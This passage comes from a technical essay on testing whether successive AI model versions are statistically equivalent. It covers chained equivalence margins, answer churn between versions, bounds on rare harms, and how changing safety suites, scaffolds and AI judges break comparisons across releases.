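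Even then, five links between truly equal models would probably not all pass. If each link independently has an 80% chance of passing, all five pass only 33% of the time. The risk of a false guarantee, though, doesn't grow with the length of the chain. If the ends are at least 2 points apart, at least one link must differ by 0.4 points or more, and that link has at most a 5% chance of passing. This protection disappears if a developer tests twenty candidate models at a link and releases whichever one passes, because each candidate is another chance for a lucky result. A tester needs fewer test items if they add up the five estimated gaps and their errors instead of the five margins.

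### Comparing the first model with the last

If every model in the lineage answered the same items and the results were saved, a tester can skip the chain and run a paired test on the first and last models' per-item results, using the full 2-point margin.

The first and last models in a lineage may disagree on more items than neighbouring models do. Any item on which the first and last models differ must have changed at some link, so five links with 12% churn each can produce at most 60% churn between the ends. At 60% churn, a direct equivalence test of the first and last models needs about 12,800 items, a fifth of the 64,200 needed to test each link of the chain. If churn between the ends is still 12%, the direct test needs only 2,570.

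The saving from a paired test depends on having records that link each problem's results across conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when language models should use tools instead of longer reasoning, tested models on 5,000 problems under several conditions and kept the individual results, but without these links, so a paired test was impossible. The paper calls its equivalence claim "suggestive" until someone runs such a test, which would need no new model calls.

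A useful record includes an identifier for each item, the exact prompt, the model's full output and the score. With the full outputs, anyone can rescore an old model when the scoring rules change, even if the developer has withdrawn it. In Singh's GSM8K example, changing the answer filter alone moved accuracy by 33 points.

### Studies that tested every pair

Some researchers test every pair in a group instead of relying on transitivity. Their results also show how equivalence fails along a chain.

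Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, trained five variants of a small language model. In a mixture-of-experts model, each piece of text passes through only a few of many small subnetworks, and the variants differed in how they chose those subnetworks. Ternovtsii and Bilak compared all 10 pairs of variants on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Every pair passed the equivalence test with a margin of 0.03, but only five passed with a stricter margin of 0.02.

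If equivalence were transitive, comparing every pair of five models could not produce exactly five passes. Transitivity would sort the models into separate groups, with only the pairs inside a group counted as equivalent. One group of five makes 10 equivalent pairs, a group of four and a single model make 6, a group of three and a group of two make 4, and every other arrangement makes fewer. Exactly five passes therefore means that at least one model passed as equivalent to two others that did not pass as equivalent to each other.

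The published intervals include one case where equivalence claims are not transitive. The variant called Deep is equivalent to Asymmetric within a margin of 0.02, and Asymmetric is equivalent to Decoupled, but Deep is not shown to be equivalent to Decoupled. The estimated differences for the first two pairs, 0.004 and 0.012, add up to 0.016 between Deep and Decoupled. That estimate is inside the margin, so the true difference may be too, but its 95% interval extends to 0.024, so the test cannot rule out a difference larger than the margin. More test data might let the pair pass.

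In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated ten models' answers to 62 questions against answers written by experts. "Drift" here means distance from the expert's answer, not change over time. Eight of the models had average deviations between 77.6% and 80.5%. All 28 pairs of these eight passed an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, and 24 passed with a margin of 3 points. Equivalence at 3 points is therefore not transitive. If it were, the eight models would divide into groups in which every pair passed, and no pair from different groups would pass. A single group would give 28 passing pairs, and any other division would give at most 21.

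These counts need some caution. Aledhari and colleagues describe an unpaired test, but the confidence intervals they print for each model are so wide that no pair could pass such a test at 3 points, even with identical averages. Many pairs could have passed a paired test, because the eight models did well and badly on much the same questions.

*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports differences that are detectable but within the equivalence margin. It compares each model's accuracy on logic puzzles in English and Korean, rather than comparing models with each other. Across 12 models, the gaps ranged from 2.7 points in favour of Korean to 5.0 in favour of English, and all 12 models passed the equivalence test at a margin of 10 points. On the 900 puzzles that matched item for item, McNemar's test detected a difference for four models. The largest of these four differences was 4.8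 points, less than half the margin.

A 10-point margin would be much too loose for comparing the models with each other. On the English versions of the translated puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and Gemini 3.1 scored 75.8%. With 2,400 puzzles each, the two would count as equivalent under that margin.

### Tests that cannot tell models apart

A passed equivalence test means little if the suite would have given similar scores to very different models. Suppose 950 of 1,000 items are so easy that every model gets them right. If a new model falls from 80% to 40% on the other 50 items and changes on nothing else, it loses 20 items, or 2 points of total score, and passes as equivalent at a 3-point margin. This ceiling effect makes equivalence easy to show, because models that get nearly everything right have little room to disagree, and a test needs fewer items when few results change between models.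 Once a lineage of models reaches a suite's ceiling, every later comparison is likely to pass.

Scores near the bottom of a scale can also hide differences between models. Choi and colleagues excluded three models that scored below 3% overall from their language comparison. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, got 2.3% of the translated puzzles right in English and 1.2% in Korean, so it could hardly have shown a large gap. Aledhari and colleagues found eight models equivalent, with average ratings of about 1.8 to 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. They acknowledge that the scale may compress differences, which could account for part of the models' agreement.

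Medical researchers say that a trial has assay sensitivity if it can distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority trials, explains why a lack of assay sensitivity is a worse problem in these trials. A trial designed to show that a new drug is better will probably fail without it, but a non-inferiority trial may still succeed. The European Medicines Agency suggests including a placebo group where possible, to show whether the trial can detect a difference.

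Testers of AI models can add a model they know to be worse, such as an early version or a deliberately weakened copy, and check that it fails the equivalence test. This avoids the ethical problem of withholding treatment in a clinical trial. Ternovtsii and Bilak included a similar control, although theirs was better than the five variants. It had a larger and more conventional routing component, and its loss was 0.033 lower than the best variant's. That difference is outside even the 0.03 margin, so the test could at least detect a gap of that size.

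### Variation between runs

A model's answers can change between runs, so even comparing a model with itself can show churn. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each of a tenth of the items right, the results of two runs will differ on about 5% of all items. Testers can measure this churn by running the reference model twice, and reduce it by running every item several times and averaging the results.

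Repeated runs show how steady a score is on a particular set of questions. That is enough for what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, but showing how the models would compare on other questions of the same kind requires more items. For example, *The Deterministic Horizon* based its equivalence tests on averages of three runs, which barely varied because the server was the only source of variation. In one set of comparisons, the gaps came out at more than 30 standard deviations, and *The Deterministic Horizon* warns against interpreting that number as an ordinary effect size.

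Results also vary between training runs of the same design. When Ternovtsii and Bilak retrained one of their variants from a different random starting point, its loss changed by 0.013, well over half of the stricter margin. A developer who releases one trained model needs to compare that specific model with its predecessor, because results from another run may not carry over.

### Harms too rare to see

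The most serious failures may happen once in thousands of uses, and suites of ordinary size can barely tell models apart at such low rates. If a model causes no harm in 1,000 independent trials, its true rate of harm could still be about 0.3%. A model with that rate would get through 1,000 trials without an incident 5% of the time (0.997 to the power 1,000), so the result rules out higher rates at 95% confidence. When no harm occurs, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without an incident.

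Two models that both score zero may still differ. A model with a true incident rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of producing no incidents in 1,000 trials, and one with a rate of 0.001% has a 99% chance, even though the first causes harm a hundred times as often. An equivalence margin in percentage points is little help in telling them apart, because their rates differ by less than 0.1 points.

A tester could instead set the limit as a ratio, for example that the new model's rate must be less than twice the old one's. If the two rates are equal, the tester needs about 26 incidents from each model for an 80% chance of showing this. At a rate of 0.1%, that takes about 26,000 trials per model. Ratios also multiply along a chain of comparisons, so if each of five links allows the rate to double, the whole chain allows it to rise 32-fold.

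For rare harms, it is usually better to put an upper limit on each model's incident rate separately than to compare models. A developer who runs 3,000 trials on every new model and finds no incidents can say each time that the rate is below about 0.1%. Each limit is set without reference to earlier models, so error doesn't accumulate from one release to the next. The limit holds for real use only if the trials resemble it.

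### Who should set the margin

The margin often determines whether two models count as equivalent. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of language models as maths tutors, compared six conditions in all 15 pairs. Three pairs were equivalent at a margin of 5 points, and all 15 were at 10 points.

Researchers have justified their margins in several ways. Choi and colleagues matched theirs to the width of the bands they used to define difficulty. Aledhari and colleagues chose 5 points because it was small compared with the gap of 30 points or more between their eight similar models and the two best ones. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that, and also reported results for 5 and 7 points. Showing that a margin is small relative to something else in the study may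 be enough for a scientific comparison, but a regulator can't learn from it how much extra harm a difference of that size would cause. Rater disagreement is a particularly weak standard for safety because disagreements largely average out over many items, while a consistent decline in quality does not.

Lakens suggests that psychologists who have no better basis for choosing an equivalence margin should set it at the smallest effect they have the resources to test. With 100 people in each group, that is about 0.41 standard deviations. In safety testing, this rule would give developers an incentive to test less, since a smaller suite would justify a wider margin.

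Drug regulators start from the consequences. According to Gladstone and Vach, US and European guidelines ask for two margins: one that preserves part of the old drug's effect, typically at least half, and one equal to the largest clinically acceptable loss. The trial must use the narrower one. The second margin matters a great deal for AI safeguards. Suppose a model complies with 60% of harmful requests without safeguards and 10% with them. Preserving half of that effect would let compliance rise to 35%, which few assessors would accept. A margin based on consequences would start from the number of additional harmful replies. If a model receives a million harmful requests a year, each additional percentage point of compliance means 10,000 more harmful replies.

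The developer pays for the test and benefits when the model passes, so it has two reasons to prefer a wide margin. Gladstone and Vach raise the same possibility about drug trials, where wide margins save the time and cost of very large studies. It makes more sense for a regulator, or whoever else is responsible for the harm, to set the total loss that a lineage may accumulate and publish it before anyone sees results. The developer can then decide how many links to divide it among and how many items to run.

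The limits need not be the same in both directions. An assessor might let a new model's rate of compliance with harmful requests be at most 1 percentage point higher than its predecessor's, but any amount lower. Refusals of harmless requests would then need their own limit, since they may rise as compliance with harmful requests falls, as they did in the compressed Llama model that Kaya tested.

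## Equal total scores with different answers

Two models' total scores can fall within the equivalence margin even if the models differ on many individual items. A new model can fail items that its predecessor got right and gain as many points on others, which leaves the total unchanged.

### How opposite changes cancel

Suppose models A and B each get 800 of the same 1,000 items right.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
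|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| A wrong | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The 60 items that only A got right and the 60 that only B got right cancel in the total, so the net change is zero. Churn is the sum of the two numbers, 120 items or 12%. McNemar's test detects no difference here because it tests only for an imbalance between the two numbers. It would also detect none if each were 200 and the models disagreed on 40% of the items. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, so 40% is the most these totals allow.

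In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six compression schemes for language models on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They called these changes "flips". Researchers had already studied the same effect in ordinary classifiers for years under the name "churn".

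This balance is surprising because compression ought to lower the score. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. Dutta and colleagues found that wrong answers change more easily because the two leading options are closer in probability. In one 4-bit copy of Llama-2-70B, 5.0% of right answers changed on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 13.2% of wrong ones. Even these rates don't guarantee a balance. If a model started with 60% right, 3.0% of all items would go from right to wrong and another 5.3% would have their wrong answer changed, so more than half of those 5.3% would have to become right to keep the score equal. Dutta and colleagues point out that more than a third of changed wrong answers become right, because the remaining options are not equally likely.

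Between successive versions of a model, gains and losses partly cancel because items the old model always missed can only improve, while those it always got right can only get worse. When *Beyond the Mean* compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, 163 of the 454 hardest items it analysed improved and none got worse, while 105 of the 187 easiest got worse and none improved. These limits don't explain why Llama 3.1 got worse in physics but improved in economics, law and psychology, or why Qwen 3 got worse in law.

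### Churn along a chain

An item on which A and C differ must have changed at one of the links, so churn obeys the triangle inequality, as score differences do:

churn(A, C) ≤ churn(A, B) + churn(B, C)

Suppose every model in a lineage scores 80%, so total scores show no change, but at each link 60 of the 1,000 items go from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right. The first and third models can then disagree on 24% of items, and the first and fourth on 36%. The first and fifth can disagree on 40%, the maximum for two models that each score 80%. If the changes fall at random, some items change back, so churn from the first model grows more slowly, reaching 12% after one link, 19.5% after two and 29% after five. It levels off at 32%, the churn expected between two models that each score 80% and whose correct answers are statistically independent (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

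Xu and Wu recorded a real case on IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. The table uses one randomly chosen reply from each model to each of 300 prompts.

| Comparison | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net change | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 42 | 19 | +23 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 47 | −22 | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | 31 | +1 | 63 |

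The total scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by one item, but the models disagree on 63 items, or 21%. The two links between them add up to 133 changes. The direct comparison has 70 fewer because 35 items changed at the first link and changed back at the second, so each adds two changes to the sum and none to the direct comparison.

### Singh's comparisons, audit and experiment

Singh drew the 1,707 single-task comparisons of compressed models with their originals from item-by-item results others had published. The models ranged from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median churn was 12%, which was 5.4 times the median net change in accuracy of 2.2 points. Within a typical comparison the ratio was lower, at 3.85, excluding the 145 comparisons with identical scores. In the most extreme of those 145, 34 of 198 items went from right to wrong and 34 went from wrong to right, so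 about a third of the results changed.

Newer compression methods cause less churn. Median churn was 4.8% in the 309 comparisons from one vendor, against 13.7% in the older copies made by the community. Net changes were smaller by almost the same factor, so the ratio of churn to net change was about 5.2 in both groups.

However, a reader can't estimate churn by multiplying a published change in accuracy by five, because the ratio depends on the length of the test. If changes in both directions are equally likely, churn of 12% on 100 items gives a median net change of about 2.3 points, a fifth of the churn. On 1,000 items it gives about 0.7 points, a sixteenth. Most of Singh's comparisons come from MMLU, which is scored separately by subject, and many of them cover few items. Chance alone could therefore produce much of the observed ratio. The collection also reflects what people chose to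 publish, so it doesn't describe compression in general.

Before auditing published equivalence claims, Singh registered the rules and fixed a list of 17 claims from research papers, model cards and vendors' documents. One claim dropped out because its source never stated it in words. None of the other 16 had a margin declared in advance or item-by-item results for the tasks it relied on, though three sources had released such results for other tasks. Five claims gave too little usable information for a numerical check. Of the remaining 11, ten rested on enough items to support a 2-point margin by Singh's formula. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, had 1,838 items, slightly fewer than the 2,010 needed. The missing item results were therefore a bigger problem than small samples, because no outsider could run the paired test or calculate the churn without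 those results.

The audit doesn't show that any of the claims is false. No source reported its churn, so Singh had to use a rate from similar comparisons. The number of undersized evaluations also changed from one to five, then to four and back to one, as Singh reinterpreted the registered rules. Singh discloses all of these changes.

Singh compared copies of the same model compressed with two methods, GPTQ and AWQ. Both reduce weights to 4 bits and use a calibration sample of ordinary texts to decide how to round them. Singh compressed four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with each method, using the same five samples for both, and tested the copies on MMLU and GSM8K. In five of the eight combinations of model and test, changing the calibration sample reversed which method scored higher. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the average scores were 74.3% with GPTQ and 73.7% with AWQ, but the copies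 disagreed on 17.7% of items.

Three of the five reversals were on GSM8K, in cases where 1,000 items were too few to resolve the average gap between the methods. The two on MMLU, which has 14,042 items, are better evidence that the calibration sample matters. Averaging over five samples gave a more stable ranking than any single sample. The experiment covers only 4-bit copies of fairly small models, so it can't show how often rankings would reverse elsewhere. Still, a developer who compresses each release with a fresh sample may be adding churn unrelated to the release itself.

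### Subtracting the churn of a rerun

Some results change between runs even when the model stays the same. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 14 models answered the same 294 queries twice, and 221 of the 4,116 results (5.4%) flipped. Rates for individual models ranged from zero to 10.9%. The scorer can add to this variation. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran an AI judge with its version fixed and temperature at zero, and about 5% of its verdicts on pairs of replies differed between runs.

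A tester can subtract this baseline by running both models twice:

excess churn = churn between A and B − ½ × (churn between two runs of A + churn between two runs of B)

If A and B disagree on 12% of items, two runs of A disagree on 5%, and two runs of B disagree on 7%, the excess disagreement is 12% minus the average of 5% and 7%, or 6 percentage points. The formula needs reruns of both models because one may be much less stable than the other. The runs should also alternate between the models so that a temporary problem on the provider's servers isn't mistaken for a property of one model.

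*Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) similarly subtracts run-to-run differences for a system that looks up documents before answering. After the document collection changed, answers to 100 questions differed 6.25 percentage points more often than they did between repeated runs, although accuracy was exactly the same.

The subtraction causes a problem for chains because excess churn does not obey the triangle inequality. If A gets an item right with probability p and B with probability q, the excess on that item is (p − q)². Suppose the chance of success on some items rises from 20% in A to 50% in B and 80% in C. The excess on those items is 9% at each link but 36% between A and C, twice the sum of the excesses at the links. Over k links, the excess between the ends can be up to k times that sum. The average absolute difference in success rates does obey the triangle inequality, but estimating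 it well takes many runs of every item.

With 50 runs per item, Xu and Wu counted an item as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant. Between 12% and 24% of items met this standard, depending on the test and the pair of models. When they shuffled the results between models 1,000 times, they found almost no false changes. In every comparison, some items got reliably better and others got reliably worse. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, for example, the score on a set of olympiad maths problems rose by 7.3 points, but 6% of the problems got reliably worse. The shares of reliably changed items would be lower on most tests, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models' scores were neither nearly perfect nor very low.

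*Beyond the Mean* ran each of 2,000 questions 10 times per model and found reliable changes in 21% of items from Llama 3 to 3.1 and 28% from Qwen 2.5 to 3, while the net gains were 1.6 and 2.8 points. Its estimates are rougher because it made fewer runs and applied the same noise threshold to easy and hard items. For the Llama pair, a comparison using one run of each model missed 42% of the reliably changed items, and 25% of the items it flagged had not reliably changed. Net gaps also need repeated testing. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) retested two gaps between neighbouring Claude versions and confirmed only one.

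When a model is rerun, changes in its answers tend to balance out, so a lopsided pattern is a sign of real change. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) studied a way of speeding up models by running fewer of their internal subnetworks. They gave one model 472 harmful requests, phrased to discourage refusal. Between two ordinary runs, 9 replies went from safe to harmful and 11 went the other way. With fewer subnetworks, 101 went from safe to harmful and about 14 went the other way. Accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 2 points.

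A rerun baseline can also be too low. In Kaya's setup, the original models gave identical replies when rerun, so their churn was zero, but some verdicts changed even with the 8-bit copies. Kaya therefore used the 8-bit copies as the baseline for the 4-bit ones and concluded that a changed verdict on a single prompt is not evidence of an effect.

### When changed answers matter

Churn matters little if the items are interchangeable samples of the task and users care only about the average. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough in that case. Churn matters more to a business whose software depends on particular answers. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives stored replies and regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken anything, as examples. Churn also matters to users who work in one subject, such as the lawyers who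 would have lost out by moving to Qwen 3.

Whether an answer counts as lost also depends on the user. The IFBench score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points under scoring that tolerates formatting differences. A person reading the replies might not notice the change, but a program that requires an exact format could fail.

Users who depend on particular answers need to know how many they will lose when the model changes. Unlike churn, this number depends on the direction of the change. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), models judged whether documents were relevant to a search. Moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, and moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. Developers can't yet predict such losses reliably. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level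 LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested measures such as the model's confidence and found none that worked best across tasks and updates.

### A few severe items

In safety tests, new successes can offset new failures and hide them in the total score. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested models after compressing the intermediate results they store while writing. With 4-bit storage, Mixtral-8x7B refused 123 of 320 harmful requests, up from 120. But it complied with 19 requests it had refused before, and refused 22 others for the first time.

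Whether such a trade is acceptable depends on which requests changed. Suppose 10 of 1,000 harmful requests ask for help with weapons that could kill thousands of people. A new model complies with all 10, which its predecessor refused, but refuses 10 petty fraud requests that its predecessor complied with. The total score is unchanged, and churn is 2%, less than many models show when the same test is rerun. A tester would catch the problem only by reporting the severe items separately and running each of them many times.

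For severe items, the tester should not subtract the rerun baseline. Subtracting it helps show whether an update changed anything, but not whether the model is safe. If two models each comply with a weapons request in 5% of runs, the excess churn between them is zero, but a user who makes 20 independent attempts with either model still has a 64% chance of getting help at least once.

A developer can instead require each new model to handle safely every severe item that its predecessor handled safely. This relation is transitive, like "at least as safe as". For models whose replies vary, the chance of a safe reply must not fall on any severe item. If the rule covered a whole suite, ordinary churn would break it at almost every link, but a list of severe items is short enough to run hundreds of times at each release. Those runs can still miss small drops, so the developer should also compare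 each new model's results with the first model's.

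## When each comparison uses different tests

Differences add up predictably along a chain of comparisons only if every comparison uses the same suite. But developers replace tests, rewrite prompts and change scoring rules between releases, so a chain may compare A with B on one suite, S, and B with C on another, T.

### What the two suites share

Suppose models A and B give the same answer to every item in suite S, and models B and C give the same answer to every item in suite T. On any item in both suites, A and C both match B, so they match each other. But nobody has run C on the items that are only in S, or A on the items that are only in T. If each suite has 1,000 items and they share 100, A and C could disagree on the other 1,800. If the suites share no items, the two comparisons don't show whether A and C agree on any item.

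Equal total scores don't guarantee agreement even on the shared items. In this example, each suite has four items, and items 3 and 4 belong to both.

| Item | Suite | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | Wrong | Right | Not run |
| 2 | S | Wrong | Wrong | Not run |
| 3 | S and T | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 4 | S and T | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 5 | T | Not run | Right | Right |
| 6 | T | Not run | Wrong | Right |

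A and B each get two of the four items in S right, and B and C each get two of the four items in T right. But A gets both of the items that S and T share right, while C gets both wrong.

### From a finite suite to untested cases

Perfect agreement on one suite doesn't rule out disagreement on another. For any finite suite, a programmer could build a system that sends the suite's items to model A and every other request to a different model. The system would match A on the whole suite but might differ from it on any other request.

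To generalise, a tester has to assume something about how the test items relate to untested cases. The simplest assumption is random sampling. If A and B agree on 1,000 items drawn at random from users' requests, then with 95% confidence they disagree on less than about 0.3% of such requests. If B and C also agree on 1,000 random requests, then A and C disagree on less than about 0.6%, but confidence falls to 90% because either of the two limits could be wrong. This reasoning holds even when S and T have no items in common, as long as both are random samples of the same population.

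Testers can instead rely on coverage. They divide possible requests into classes, assume that a model treats all requests in a class alike, and test a few from each. This works well for ordinary software but less well for language models, because a jailbreak can turn a refusal into compliance by rephrasing the request. Both approaches also assume that models behave the same way in tests as in use.

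One safety check in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) comes close to random sampling. OpenAI sampled uniformly from past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, excluding those with images or other media and those of users who don't let it use their data to improve models. It then had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each sampled conversation. The predicted rate of prohibited content was on average about the same as for GPT-5.5. Only two categories changed significantly: prohibited sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and prohibited replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%.

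The population of conversations changes from one model to the next, however. OpenAI sampled conversations with GPT-5.2 for its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), and people may use a newer model for different things. OpenAI also changed the simulation so much after GPT-5.5 that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for that model.

### Tests that change between releases

OpenAI's system cards from March, July and September 2026 show how quickly a suite can change. The main tests of prohibited content are now the Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations modelled on real use. OpenAI introduced them because its earlier standard tests had become relatively saturated (models already scored close to the maximum). In March, it also replaced its jailbreak test with a harder one in which the attacker adapts over several turns. In July, it merged the separate tests for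 hate and harassment. In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) changed the main measure from "not_unsafe", which covered the model's output, to a "safe completion rate", which also covers its actions. OpenAI dropped two other tests that month because recent models had saturated them.

All three cards warn that scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the scores published at launch. The July and September cards add that readers should generally not compare scores from earlier cards directly with the new ones.

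Chaining results from separate reports can understate the gap between two models, as scores on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, show. In March, OpenAI reported 63.3% for GPT-5.2 and 62.6% for GPT-5.4, a gap of 0.7 points. In July, it reported 55.7% for GPT-5.4 and 55.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol before adjusting for the length of answers, a gap of 0.1. Adding the two gaps would put GPT-5.2 and Sol within 0.8 points of each other. But in July OpenAI also reported 60.7% for GPT-5.2, which is 5.1 points above Sol.

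The triangle inequality can't link GPT-5.2 and Sol through GPT-5.4, because it requires GPT-5.4 to have a single score, and that score fell by 6.9 points between the two cards. OpenAI doesn't explain the drop, but GPT-5.4's answers averaged 3,311 characters in March and 2,275 in July, and HealthBench can give longer answers higher scores. After July's adjustment for length, Sol scores 0.2 points higher than GPT-5.2, so whether the two count as equal depends on the scoring rule.

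A new suite can also favour the new model. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly. For one of the jailbreak tests in the September card, AI attackers wrote prompts designed to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it therefore expects lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If models A and B each independently mishandle 5% of requests, A would score 0% and B about 95% on a suite made up only of A's failures, even though they are equally safe. Half of the jailbreak prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Those prompts test whether Astra's defences extend to unfamiliar attacks, but they don't remove the bias against the older models.

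### Same questions, different scaffold

Results can change even when the questions stay the same. A scaffold is the software around a model that prompts it, gives it tools or splits up its work. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety tests, both directly and inside three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 responses. The first scaffold, ReAct, let the model reason in steps and use simple tools. The second added another copy of the model as a critic. The third, map-reduce, split each question into parts for separate workers and combined their answers.

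Gringras set an equivalence margin of 2 points in advance. Averaged over all models and tests, ReAct and the critic each lowered the share of safe responses by 0.8 points, so both passed as equivalent to direct testing. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. But only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and test passed when Gringras examined them separately. The critic, for example, raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, by 4.1 points, but losses on other tests offset this gain in the average.

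Averaging over models hid even larger changes. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce changed the overall score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. Over all four tests, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 3.2 points above Llama 4 when tested directly and 12.8 points below it under map-reduce. A comparison of models tested directly therefore can't be combined with one made inside a scaffold such as map-reduce.

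Much of this may come from the measurement rather than a change in the models' safety. Most test questions were multiple-choice, and the map-reduce workers usually didn't see the answer options. In a separate experiment on matched questions, Gringras found that switching from multiple-choice to open-ended answers raised the sycophancy score from 33.7% to 53.3% (higher is better) and changed which model came first. The two formats also used different scoring methods. Either kind of change breaks the comparison for someone chaining published scores.

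### Changes in scoring and judges

The change of answer filter that more than doubled one model's GSM8K score was accidental. According to Singh, it was one of two configuration defects that appeared within eight days, even though the version of the testing software was fixed. Singh then changed the test configuration of one small uncompressed model in five ways. Each change caused 0.8 to 1.6 times as much churn as compressing the model did on average. This small exploratory study of one model suggests that a developer who updates the testing software between links could mistake the effects of the update for a change in the model.

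Many tests use a language model as a judge, and developers replace judges too. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and a judge that did this when grading language models would make almost any two look equal.

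When Zhang and Yang selected the top 30% of proposals, between 37% and 59% of the selection changed with a new version of the judge. Some of this was ordinary variation between runs, but the new version added 12 percentage points for Qwen, 14 for Mistral and 35 for Gemma.

No single adjustment corrected for these changes. Applying the same formula to all scores could bring Qwen's average back into line, but it removed less than 8% of the variation between individual proposals. It is safer to save every model's replies and have the same judge grade both sides of each comparison. Zhang and Yang recommend first checking a new judge on a fixed set of examples, which takes about 200 calls. A small set can still mislead. As a judge, GPT-5.5 appeared 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the fixed set but 0.73 stricter on a larger pool.

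Zhang and Yang also tested whether repeatedly revising a proposal to suit one judge produces gains specific to that judge. Over six rounds, they ruled out gains of about 0.26 standard deviations or more. They calculated this limit from the data instead of setting it in advance, so they don't treat it as proof of equivalence. They warn that their bounds don't rule out smaller effects building up over repeated generations. For example, an undetected gain of 0.2 standard deviations in each of five generations would add up to a full standard deviation.

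### How far benchmarks agree

Changing tests would matter less if all tests ranked models in the same order. Researchers often use Kendall's tau to measure how closely two tests' rankings agree. When there are no ties, tau is the share of model pairs that the two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.88 then means the tests agree on 94% of pairs, and a tau of 0.51 means they agree on about three quarters.

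Different tests of ability often rank models similarly. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, compared 20 ways of building question-answering systems. Tests written by people ranked them similarly, with tau between 0.69 and 0.94, but a set of artificial tests called bAbI did not. *Benchmark^2* (2026) found a tau of 0.99 between two tests of difficult maths. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, fitted an overall ranking to scores that developers had published. Its average correlation with rankings on tests left out of the fit was 0.80 to 0.84.

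Other results are less encouraging. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), models typically moved six or seven places in the rankings between tests of common sense and more practical tasks. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared tests written in a local language with translated versions of MMLU. Tau was as high as 0.89 but only 0.51 for a test of facts about Sweden, perhaps partly because that test had just 224 questions. The paper cautions that even a high correlation may show only that strong models do well on most things.

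Safety tests agree less. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, so a new model could match its predecessor on BBQ by reasoning equally well, even if it had become more biased. Weak agreement may also mean that the benchmarks define a concept in different but valid ways, as Desai and colleagues note, but a result on one still can't replace a result on another.

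Rank correlations are also a poor guide to equivalence between neighbouring models. Large gaps between weak and strong models can produce a high correlation even if the order of similar models is close to random. Two tests can also rank models in the same order but show gaps of different sizes. For example, the July card reports two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. GPT-5.4 scored 99.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 100% on the test called Connectors, and they scored 69.7% and 91.0% on the other, which used stronger attacks. Sol scored higher on both, but with a 3-point equivalence margin the models look equivalent on Connectors and not on the other test, where they are 21 points apart.

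Models often have few published scores on the same tests. Lin and Lin's table covers 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks, but developers had published scores for only 10.3% of the model-benchmark pairs. Statistical methods can link models through tests run on only some of them, but these methods need further assumptions about what the tests measure.

### Choosing tests after seeing the results

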